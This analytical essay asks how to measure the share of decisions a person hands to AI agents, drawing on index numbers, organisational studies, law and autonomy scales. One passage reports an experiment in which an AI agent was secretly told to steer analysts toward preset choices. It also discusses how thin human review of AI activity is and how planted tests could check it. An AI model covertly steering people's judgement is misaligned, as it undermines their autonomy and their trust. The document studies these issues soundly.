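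Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. This work included extra documentation and testing, interactive dashboards, and exploratory projects that would have taken too long by hand. One researcher described running many copies of Claude to try different approaches to the same problem at once, which is close to what Ana's agent does with suppliers.

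The same staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, which allows a rough estimate of how much new work inflates a share. Of every 100 units of work, 59 involve Claude, and 27% of those, or about 16, would not have been done without it. Excluding those 16 leaves 84 units, of which 43, or 51%, involve Claude, so new work accounts for about eight of the 59 percentage points. These figures are employees' own estimates at a company that builds AI, and they measure use rather than delegation. More than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Agents have also become far more capable since the survey in August 2025, so the proportion of new work could be quite different now.

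One argument for still including the new decisions is that each of the 900 is another chance for the agent to waste Ana's money or annoy a supplier. Someone who wants to know how much unsupervised activity goes on in her name should count them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts of AI activity a week out of perhaps 50 to 100 million. If the volume doubled and people still read 50, the reviewed share would halve, which would be a real loss of oversight because nobody would have looked at the additional work.

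New decisions can also affect old ones. Ana still makes five supply decisions a month, but if the agent compares twelve mills and shows her only two, she has less to decide than before.

### Fixed and current baskets

Economists face a similar problem when they measure inflation, because people change what they buy while prices are changing. Two German economists gave their names to the standard remedies. Étienne Laspeyres took the basket of goods that people bought in an earlier period and compared its cost then with its cost now. Hermann Paasche did the same with the basket that people buy now. If p is the price of a good, q is the quantity, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later periods, the two indices are

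Laspeyres = Σ p₁q₀ / Σ p₀q₀

Paasche = Σ p₁q₁ / Σ p₀q₁

For the delegated share, the number of decisions of each kind, n, replaces the quantity, and the proportion of those decisions that the AI makes, d, replaces the price. If every decision has the same weight, the share is Σ n₀d₁ / Σ n₀ on a fixed basket and Σ n₁d₁ / Σ n₁ on a current basket.

Suppose Ana's agent starts its 900 comparisons in February, and in March she also hands over all 12 of her decisions about prices and staff.

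| Month | Change | Share on January's 100 decisions | Share on the current month's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | None | 80% | 80% |
| February | Agent adds 900 comparisons | 80% | 98% |
| March | Ana hands over prices and staff | 92% | 99.2% |

With the current basket, the delegated share rises by 18 points when Ana gives up nothing, then by only 1.2 points when she stops setting her own prices and managing her own staff, because after February the 900 comparisons far outweigh everything else. The fixed basket works better in both months, at least for finding out whether Ana is losing decisions she used to make.

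But a fixed basket of decisions leaves out any new ones, including important ones. If Ana opened an online shop in April and let the AI set all 300 of its prices, the share she has delegated, measured on January's list, would stay at 92%. An inflation index based on what households bought in 1990 would likewise omit smartphones.

The current basket also requires a January figure for decisions that nobody made in January, because Paasche's method compares two periods using the later list. February's list has 900 such decisions. If a bookkeeper assumes that Ana would have made them all, the January share is 80 ÷ 1,000, or 8%, and appears to rise to 98% in a month. If he assumes that the AI would have made them all, the share is 98% in both months. If he assumes that the AI would have made 80% of them, as it did with supply orders, the share rises from 80% to 98%. Economists have the same problem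 with new products, and one remedy is to estimate the earlier price at which nobody would have bought the product. An equivalent for a decision that nobody was making is hard to identify.

Statistical offices often compromise by renewing the basket every year and linking the results into a chain. This works badly for Ana. From January to February, she would compare the 100 decisions in both months and find no change. From February to March, she would use the new list of 1,000 and find a rise of 1.2 points. The chained share would go from 80% to about 81%, even though in March she handed over more than half of the decisions she still made. She would learn more by keeping January's list and recording new decisions separately, so she could see that February's rise came entirely from new decisions.

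### Who draws up the list

Someone has to write a fixed list of decisions, and social scientists have done so for firms. In the 1960s, Pugh, Hickson and colleagues at the University of Aston in Birmingham compared how organisations were structured. In a 1968 paper, they identified four dimensions of structure, including the concentration of authority. To measure this concentration, they took a standard list of decisions that recur in most firms and found the level of the hierarchy at which each was made.

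A later version of the Aston measures listed 23 decisions. *Autonomy of Individuals and Organizations* (Brock, 2003) gives examples such as promoting supervisors and choosing marketing territories and suppliers. An organisation's autonomy depends on how many of the listed decisions it can make without asking a higher authority. A subsidiary that could make 18 of the 23 would have 78% of the possible total, and making thousands of small choices about stationery would not raise that figure.

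Outside researchers wrote the list, so managers could not tailor it to make themselves look powerful, and other researchers could reuse it. *A Research Note* (1992) applied the Aston scale to 48 Japanese manufacturers and found that more automated factories tended to be more centralised. A standard list makes results easier to compare, but it may not suit everyone. A bakery with one shop has no marketing territories to choose, and a list written in the 1960s does not include choosing an AI agent. Brock also reports that other researchers had strong reservations about how reliably such scales measure centralisation.

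The length of the list also determines how much each decision affects the share. Brock describes a 1988 study that used only four decisions. Handing over one decision moves the share by 25 percentage points on a list of four, compared with about four points on a list of 23.

Someone would also have to write Ana's list. The company that sells her the AI could do it, but it would benefit from a list that kept her under the limit. An outside body could write one list for all small shops. This would let Ana compare herself with other bakers, but the list might leave out what she cares about most, such as her recipes. Ana could write it herself, since she knows her business best, but she might forget the decisions she makes without noticing, and she could shorten the list whenever the warnings irritated her. It is probably best for her to write the list before she starts delegating and to change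 it only on a set date.

Epstein and O'Halloran used existing sources to measure how much authority the US Congress delegates. They started with important laws that the political scientist David Mayhew had identified to study whether Congress passes fewer of them when different parties control it and the presidency. For the major provisions of each law, they relied on summaries in Congressional Quarterly, a publication that covers Congress. Neither the laws nor the provisions had been chosen to make delegation look common or rare. However, Epstein and O'Halloran decided for themselves which provisions delegated authority, and their 257 laws are a small part of what Congress passed.

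The overall figure also depends on how the laws are combined. The average delegation ratio of 28% weights every law equally, so the law that created the Martin Luther King holiday, with one major provision, counts as much as a law with 674. The average law had about 45 major provisions, of which 11.5 delegated authority, so pooling all the provisions would give 11.5 ÷ 45, or about 26%.

The delegated share depends heavily on which decisions are counted. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The 2026 Unconstitutionality Index* (2026) compares the 2,441 rules that US federal agencies issued in 2025 with the 133 laws that Congress enacted. Agencies made 95% of the combined total. The institute campaigns against regulation, and its index suits that cause because one delegating provision can lead to any number of rules. Like the 900 supplier comparisons, many of the rules exist because someone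 delegated the job of making them. But the rules also bind the public, so it would be odd to leave them out of an account of who governs.

Epstein and O'Halloran also adjusted the ratio for the conditions that Congress attaches. They checked each law for 14 kinds of constraint, including time limits, spending limits, public hearings and a requirement to report back. If r is the delegation ratio and k is the number of kinds of constraint in the law, then

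discretion = r − (k/14) × r = r × (1 − k/14)

Suppose 10 of a law's 40 major provisions delegate authority, and the law contains 7 of the 14 kinds of constraint. Its delegation ratio is 10/40, or 25%, and its discretion is 25% × (1 − 7/14), or 12.5%. Across the 257 laws, discretion averaged 18%, 10 percentage points below the average delegation ratio.

The adjustment is crude because it gives a public hearing the same weight as a veto by Congress and treats a constraint on one provision as a constraint on the whole law. Still, it reflects differences in discretion that Ana's count of 80 delegated decisions leaves out. An agent that can order any amount of flour from any mill has more discretion than one that must stay under €200 and report each order to her, but both add 20 supply orders to the AI's column.

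## When a decision counts as handed over

In Ana's table, every decision belongs entirely to her or entirely to the AI, so the degree of delegation, d, is always 0 or 1. Many real decisions fall in between. Suppose she starts tapping "approve" on each of the 60 letters before the AI sends it, while the AI still places 20 supply orders by itself. S is 20% if an approved letter counts as her decision, but still 80% if her approval is a formality.

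The bookkeepers could assign d by the AI's role. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants can consult an AI adviser, let it draft a message for their review, or let it act for them. Those roles could get a d of 0, 0.5 and 1, much as ordered scales of autonomy give one grade to a whole system. But the role doesn't show who made the choice. Ana might follow advice blindly, which would be scored 0, or watch an acting agent so closely that nothing happens against her wishes, which would be scored 1.

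### Advice and approval

Suppose Ana asks the AI which of two mills to use, it recommends the cheaper one, and she places the order herself. She may have preferred that mill all along, compared the quotes and found the advice sound, or simply copied the name. Only copying the name is delegation as Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno define it, because it involves little checking or comparison. They also cite decades of research in which people sometimes relied too much on automation and sometimes rejected it after seeing it fail. Knowing that Ana took the advice is therefore not enough to infer d.

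Asking a person how much the AI's advice swayed her won't settle whether she handed over the decision. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed prices swayed them as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

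When the AI proposes an order and Ana approves it, she makes the final decision but may have little control over it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who knows much less than her subordinate about the options will usually accept his proposal, because otherwise she must choose blindly or do nothing. He then has real authority even though she has formal authority.

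In their basic model, the manager learns what the options are worth with probability E, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. An informed manager picks the option she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves whatever he proposes. He therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − E) × e

Suppose Ana studies the market before one flour order in five, so E = 0.2, and the agent always has current prices, so e = 1. The agent then has real authority over 80% of the orders, even though Ana approves them all. Setting d = 0.8 would describe this well, but nobody could work out that value from a record of her approvals.

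Real authority can also shift without any change in the rules. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the causes of such a shift, since a busy manager has less time to inform herself. If Ana's agent sent her 900 proposals a month instead of 20, she would study a much smaller proportion of them and E would fall towards 0.

A high d isn't necessarily bad for her. If the agent ranks the options exactly as she does, she gets the flour she would have chosen herself. Aghion and Tirole also found that a subordinate has less reason to look for good options when his manager supervises him closely and often overrules him. This effect is probably weaker with an AI agent, which will compare prices whether or not she is likely to overrule it.

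### Interrupting an agent at work

An agent that needs no approval may still work under supervision. For example, Ana might watch an agent fill in an order form, able to stop it at any moment. If she doesn't stop it, she may agree with the order, or she may have stepped away. An agent that needed her approval would wait for her to come back, but this one goes ahead unless she interrupts it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the source of the earlier figure on automatic approval, covers both arrangements. The company analysed how people supervise Claude Code. It also randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers use to build their own agents.

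In Claude Code, the rate of full automatic approval rose from 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

These trends move d in opposite directions. If the bookkeepers count a session as the AI's when approval is automatic and as the user's when she approves each step, average d doubles with experience, from about 0.2 to 0.4. If they count a turn as the user's only when she interrupts it, average d falls slightly, from 0.95 to 0.91. Both calculations are crude, and sessions and turns are different units, but bookkeepers using different rules would disagree about whether experienced users delegate more.

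Anthropic explains the pattern by saying that new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but other causes may contribute. Claude Code requires approval for every action by default, and some new users may not have changed the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder projects that need more correction. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

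Many interruptions also don't take a decision back from the agent. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which probably does change what the agent decides. But in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The agent also sometimes returns a decision without being interrupted. In 35% of the cases where Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches, and a user who picks one makes a decision, but only among options the agent selected.

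In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. This figure depends heavily on sampling by tool call, because an agent that makes 500 calls is 50 times as likely to be sampled as one that makes ten. Suppose Ana supervises nine short tasks of ten calls each and leaves the AI alone for one long task of 110 calls. She was involved in 90% of the tasks but only 45% of the calls (90 of 200).

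The real sample probably has the same tilt. Human involvement was 87% for calls on the simplest tasks and 67% for calls on the most complex, which tend to need more calls, so the share of tasks with human involvement is probably higher than 73%. However, Claude judged whether a human was involved, and Anthropic's checks showed that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates as an upper bound. A person can also be involved without making the choice, so the 73% doesn't imply an average d of 0.27.

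### Rules and the room they leave

Ana can also write a rule and let the AI apply it. If the rule is "order 200 kilos from the cheapest mill whenever stock falls below 50", the AI has almost nothing to choose, so d for each order should be close to 0, even if Ana never sees the order. If the rule is "keep us in flour", the AI picks the mill, the quantity and the day, so d should be close to 1.

How much Ana hands over depends on how much the rule leaves the AI to decide, not on how often the AI consults her. She may hand over less by giving the AI a strict standing authorisation, at least while she remembers and still endorses it, than by approving 60 letters without reading them.

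Vague rules are harder to judge, but an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) suggests a way to examine them. Participants choose between the lotteries in a series of pairs, then write a prompt describing their preferences. One AI agent uses the prompt to predict their choices in new problems, and another uses their earlier choices. Participants also answer the new problems themselves, so the researchers can count how many choices each agent predicts correctly.

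Ana could run the same comparison on a dozen flour orders. A high score would show that her instruction had conveyed what she wanted, but not that d was close to 0. An agent that had learned her tastes from old invoices might score just as well without any instruction, while making every choice itself.

### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Under Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision and decisions that the law authorises. The right belongs to the person the decision affects. Ana's choice of flour falls outside it, but a job applicant whom her agent rejected might be able to invoke it.

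Read literally, "solely" covers only decisions where d is 1, so a company could escape the rule by paying someone to click "confirm". Guidance that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018 is meant to prevent this by requiring that human oversight be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer with authority but no competence has only what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority.

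The EU Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency explained its method in outline but withheld the details as trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges reasoned that otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score if it didn't count as having made a decision.

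The judgment doesn't define "strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score leads to refusal of a consumer loan in almost every case, but lenders may also turn down someone with a good score for other reasons, such as a lack of collateral. A poor score therefore determines the outcome almost completely, while a good score has much less influence, so one procedure would need two values of d. The evidence also covers many applications together. A single refusal can't show whether the lender deferred to the score or examined the applicant's finances and agreed with it.

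### Planted mistakes and hidden preferences

An approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing what people were approving. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. They might be approving requests without reading them, or they might be reading carefully and finding that 93% are fine.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a test that could distinguish between these explanations at AI companies: plant flawed proposals among those that AI agents send to staff for approval, then count how many the staff override. The US Transportation Security Administration already tests airport screeners in a similar way, by projecting fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the testers know. If someone planted 20 bad flour orders and Ana overrode five, the bookkeepers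 could set d for her approvals at 0.75, the share of bad orders she approved.

The result would depend on which flaws the tester planted. Ana would notice an order for 5,000 kilos but might miss that one mill charged 4% more than another, so a tester who wanted a low d could plant only absurd orders. Pistillo and colleagues also expect such tests to overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. They add that nobody has publicly reported such a test of the people who review AI activity at the leading companies.

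Experiments with deliberately wrong advice give some idea of what a test might find. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five such experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, with 3,132 participants. The participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When they saw a wrong AI suggestion, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. Ana would probably do better with flour, because people facing difficult questions have little knowledge they can use to override a suggestion.

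Planted mistakes can't show who decides when several options are reasonable. For that case, Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial from *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic. People in the trial chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured 86% of the time.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes a study in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms and recommend whether to expand it. Four times, they had to choose between two defensible methods, such as calculating results for every farm in the cooperative or only those enrolled. For each choice, the researchers picked an option at random and instructed the agent to favour it, without telling the analyst. The agent had to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence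 contradicted it.

Without any influence, the analysts would have matched the agent about half the time. A simple model turns the 86% into a value of d. Suppose they let the agent decide in a fraction d of the choices and chose independently in the rest, agreeing with it half the time by luck. Then

d + (1 − d)/2 = 0.86

which gives d = 0.72. The average hides some variation, since Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports agreement of 92% on how to measure productivity and 81% on which farms to cover.

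Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. If they would have switched 6% of the time anyway, the agent accounts for the other 54 percentage points, and d is 0.54. Forming a view first may therefore protect some independence, although these analysts may just have known more.

The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. TecnoAndroid reports that 54% of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when it didn't. The overall effect on recommendations was not statistically significant in the main analysis. When they made their recommendations, the analysts had numerical results to compare with a set threshold, but those results depended partly on the methods they had chosen under the agent's influence.

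One objection is that following a good argument is different from giving up one's judgement. Both options were sound, and the researchers had strengthened the agent's preferences, so an analyst who agreed with it may have done nothing wrong. But many analysts seem not to have noticed where their reasons came from. According to Mediafax, 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, only 15% said so, and 52% of those who completed the closing questionnaire felt that the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

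### The person's own contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the part of an outcome that only the human can account for. They use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If Z is the outcome and p(z) is the probability of each possible result, the entropy in bits is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

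A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Let Y be the automated system's recommendation. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once Y is known. The human's responsibility is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Responsibility, Resp(Z), is 0 when the recommendation always determines the outcome and 1 when the outcome has no connection to the recommendation. The degree of delegation is d = 1 − Resp(Z).

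Suppose the AI recommends two mills equally often, and Ana goes against it one time in ten, whichever mill it names. Both mills still get half the orders, so H(Z) is 1. Once the recommendation is known, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so

H(Z|Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

Ana's responsibility is 0.47, and d is 0.53. If we counted overrides instead, her share would be a tenth of the orders. Entropy gives a much larger figure because even a one-in-ten chance of an override makes each order considerably harder to predict.

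Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that classifies objects as targets. In one version, the operator must authorise each attack, and in another the attack proceeds unless she aborts it. Their model treats the two versions alike because she decides whether to attack in both, and the only difference is what happens if she does nothing. That holds for the rational operator they assume, but a real operator may be absent or distracted, and in the second version the attack would then proceed without her decision. Even assuming a rational operator, they find that human responsibility is often low when people keep major functions, and they call broad policies of keeping a human in the loop misleading.

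The formula measures how much a person influences the outcome, which can differ from how much they think about it. If Ana studied every quote and always reached the AI's answer, her responsibility would be 0, the same as if she had never looked. If she rolled a ten-sided die and overrode the AI whenever it landed on 1, her responsibility would be 0.47. Planted mistakes would be a better measure of her thought in both cases, because she would catch many of them by studying the quotes but would catch them only by luck if she rolled the die.

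Neither method works for a one-time decision, such as signing a lease, because both rely on rates over many cases. Douer and Meyer describe another model that applies to single events. It sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made that person's action decisive. Ana could have stopped the lease by refusing to sign, so N is 0 and her responsibility is 1. But the same is true of everything else that needs her approval, however carelessly she gives it, so the model measures her formal authority rather than her real authority.

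The choice of method can decide whether Ana is over a limit. If the analysts in Anthropic's experiment picked both options equally often overall, the entropy measure converts their 86% agreement into a responsibility of 0.58, so d is 0.42 instead of the simple model's 0.72. If Ana approves her 60 letters as independently as the analysts chose, and fully delegates her 20 supply orders, S is (60 × 0.42 + 20) ÷ 100, or 45%, by the entropy measure and (60 × 0.72 + 20) ÷ 100, or 63%, by the simple model. She would exceed a 60% limit only under the simple model, even if the bookkeepers agreed about every letter.

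### The parts people keep

Some of this trouble comes from using one number for a whole decision, when people often keep one part of a task and hand over another. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The classifier sorted them into planning, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and execution, such as which files to change, and attributed each to Claude or the user. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

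That gives a d of 0.3 for planning and 0.8 for execution. The overall d is 0.55 if there are equal numbers of planning and execution decisions, and 0.7 if there are four execution decisions for every planning decision. The classifier had to attribute each decision to either the user or Claude, even when Claude suggested an approach and the user accepted it.

Counting actions instead would suggest that experts handed over more than novices, since an expert's prompt set off about 12 actions by Claude and a novice's about five. But experts also gave more precise directions and recovered more often when a session ran into trouble.

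Wheeler and colleagues found a similar division in what people want from AI in everyday life. When they asked how much of a task a fully capable AI should do, respondents chose "the entire amount" in 15% of cases and "none" in 16%. Respondents chose complete handover most often for communication (25%) and least often for mental health and emotional support (10%). In the usable written answers, people asked the AI to carry out the task itself 48% of the time, to help or work alongside them 66% of the time, and to do both about a quarter of the time. One respondent wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any.

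Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the human, which is less than the survey's emphasis on human oversight might suggest. But respondents were asked how the AI should perform the task, so those who took their final say for granted had little reason to mention it. A person can also want the AI to do most of the work and still want to be closely involved. After adjusting for trust and other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found no link between how much collaboration respondents thought a task needed and how much of it they would automate.

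Ana could describe such an arrangement by splitting the flour order into its three choices again and assigning a d of 0 to the mill and a d of 1 to both the quantity and the delivery day. This is more informative than a d of 0.67 for the whole order.

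## What autonomy levels add to a share

Ana's bookkeepers won't have time to split every decision into parts and judge each one. They could instead use one of the scales engineers use to grade how much a system does without a person. Each grade is called an *autonomy level*, and the bookkeepers could use it to set the degree of delegation, d, for any decision made partly by Ana and partly by the AI.

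Designers of automated systems traditionally assigned each task either to the person or to the machine, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They later turned to intermediate levels of automation, hoping that operators who stayed involved would keep track of events and perform better when they had to step in.

### Ten levels, four functions and a car

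Most later scales of autonomy derive from the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), and it is easy to apply to an order of flour.

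| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so Ana does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the mills she could order from |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Orders from that mill if Ana approves |
| 6 | Orders unless Ana vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Orders, then always tells her |
| 8 | Orders, and tells her only if she asks |
| 9 | Orders, and tells her only if it decides to |
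| 10 | Decides everything and ignores her |

The steps don't all measure the same thing. From level 2 to level 4, the computer narrows Ana's options. From 5 to 7, she stops having to approve the order and then loses the chance to veto it. From 7 to 9, she loses only information about what the computer did. A bookkeeper who cares about who chose the mill would set d to 1 at levels 7, 8 and 9, while one who cares whether Ana could catch a mistake would give them different values.

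Parasuraman and his co-authors also graded four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Ana's agent might check the stock and forecast sales without involving her, but only suggest a mill.

The best-known scale of autonomy is for cars. The engineering association SAE International first published its standard J3016 in 2014, with levels from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a person drives, with varying amounts of help. At level 3, the car drives itself, but the person must take over when prompted. At level 4, nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within stated operating conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Level 5 has no such restrictions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the standard as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

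A share depends heavily on the conditions in which a feature works. Suppose Ana's delivery van has a level 4 feature that works only on motorways. If she does a fifth of her driving there, the feature can do at most 20% of it. Another driver's van might have a level 3 feature that works on most of the roads he uses, and that feature would do far more of his driving.

### Scales for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays. The user is an operator at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5.

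They illustrate the levels with one request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the user and agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3, the agent leads but asks which literature to explore further, and the user can send comments but can't edit its work directly. At level 4, the agent picks a format for the report and only asks the user to confirm. At level 5, the agent delivers the finished report, and until then the user can only read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch.

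The AI model, its tools and the computer are the same in all five versions. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can design an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. This suits a share-based limit, which concerns what Ana hands over rather than what the AI could do if she let it.

They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it does sums all day without supervision. A high autonomy level therefore doesn't show that an agent decides much.

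Epoch AI's scale for research tasks grades the AI's contribution instead. At 0, people don't use AI for the task. At 1, it is occasionally convenient, and at 2 it assists while a person mostly leads. At 3 it collaborates, doing large parts of the task under close direction. At 4 it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the results. At 5 it works with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective.

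The same level can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one in which a level 1 system can do a single automated task and a level 2 system can do a range of them, so the lower levels measure breadth. In another, level 2 is "AI as a consultant", whereas the consultant at level 3 of Feng's scale is the user. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has levels from AL0 to AL4, but Anthropic uses the same abbreviation for Epoch AI's levels, where AL4 is one below the top. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has another five levels, A0 to A4, and states that they are not meant to be universal.

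The choice of scale can therefore change d. Suppose Ana's agent prepares each flour order from start to finish and sends it once she approves. The bookkeepers could grade this arrangement on four scales, then convert each grade to a number by spacing that scale's levels evenly from 0 to 1.

| Scale | Range | Grade | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1–10 | 5 | 0.44 |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | 0–4 | 2 | 0.50 |
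| Feng and colleagues | 1–5 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Epoch AI | 0–5 | 4 | 0.80 |

If Ana handled all 80 of her delegated decisions this way, S would be 36% on the oldest scale and 64% on Epoch AI's. The arrangement is the same in each row, but S differs because the oldest scale has five levels above approval and Epoch AI's has one. Three of those five levels differ only in how much the person hears afterwards.

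### One system, one function

Levels are still useful for calculating a share, because without them each bookkeeper would have to invent a value of d for every shared decision. If bookkeepers use a published scale, they can argue about whether an order fits the definition of level 3 or level 4, and an outsider can check their answer. Scales like the one for cars also state the conditions under which a grade applies. Ana could likewise record that her agent works at level 4 for flour orders under €200 and at level 2 for anything larger.

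Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to make such statements official. A developer would give an outside body the agent and evidence that it never exceeds a certain level. The body would test the agent and certify a maximum level for a particular environment and set of tools. Adding a tool, or moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, could invalidate the certificate.

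To find an agent's level, they propose an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a threshold, T, a user helps a little more in each round until it reaches T. The help it needed determines its level. Suppose Ana's agent gets 85% of flour orders right alone and 95% right when she approves or rejects its proposals. It would be at level 5 if T were 80% and at level 4 if T were 90%. The level measures the help the agent needs, which may differ from the help Ana gives.

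A certificate caps the autonomy of one agent in one setting, but it doesn't limit how many agents Ana uses. She could have separate agents for letters, flour, prices and staff rotas, each operating within a level 4 certificate, and make hardly any decisions herself. Someone else could have a single level 5 agent that orders printer ink. A limit on levels would allow Ana's arrangement and stop the second person's, while a limit on the share would more likely do the opposite.

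### The case against levels

Some engineers think levels describe even a single system poorly. In 2012, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the Pentagon stop trying to define levels of autonomy. The board thought levels focused attention on the computer rather than on how it works with its operator. It also objected that a military system can be at several levels at once, because it performs many functions simultaneously, some under close human control and others not.

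*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) goes further and rejects the idea that autonomy has a single dimension. It distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. One version of Ana's agent might choose flour very well but need her permission for every sack, while another might order any flour without permission but choose badly. Ranking the two on a single scale would require deciding how much skill counts as equal to a given amount of freedom.

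Defenders reply that levels have helped predict how people perform. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally helped people with routine work, but they coped worse when it failed. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. Mica Endsley, who had helped develop an earlier set of levels, argued in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018) that designers still have to decide how to divide work between people and machines, whatever they call the options.

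Feng and colleagues grade the user's role, which also answers part of the board's complaint because the grade then applies to the collaboration. But one agent can still work at several levels at once in Ana's ledger. If it only suggests the mill but sets the delivery day by itself, the bookkeepers can't give the agent one level and copy it into every row. They have to grade each decision, which is much of the work the levels were supposed to save.

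### Why an average level misleads

Even if every decision has a level, the people measuring the share can't simply average the levels. Level 4 involves more delegation than level 3, but the definitions don't make the step from 3 to 4 the same size as the step from 1 to 2. Feng and colleagues give an example of a small step, in which a level 4 agent that can earn money once its user gives a simple approval poses similar risks to a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own. The experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled suggest a larger step where a machine begins choosing actions.

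Which of two people has delegated more can depend on how the autonomy levels are scored, even when higher levels always score higher. Suppose X has two tasks at level 3, while Y has one at level 1 and one at level 4. If levels 0 to 5 score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, X averages 3 and Y averages 2.5, so X has delegated more. If they score 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, X averages 4 and Y averages 4.5, so Y has delegated more.

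The result of applying a limit to the average would therefore depend on the scoring. With even scores and a limit of 2.75, X is over the limit and Y is under it. With the doubling scores, no limit gives the same result, because Y would exceed any limit that X exceeds.

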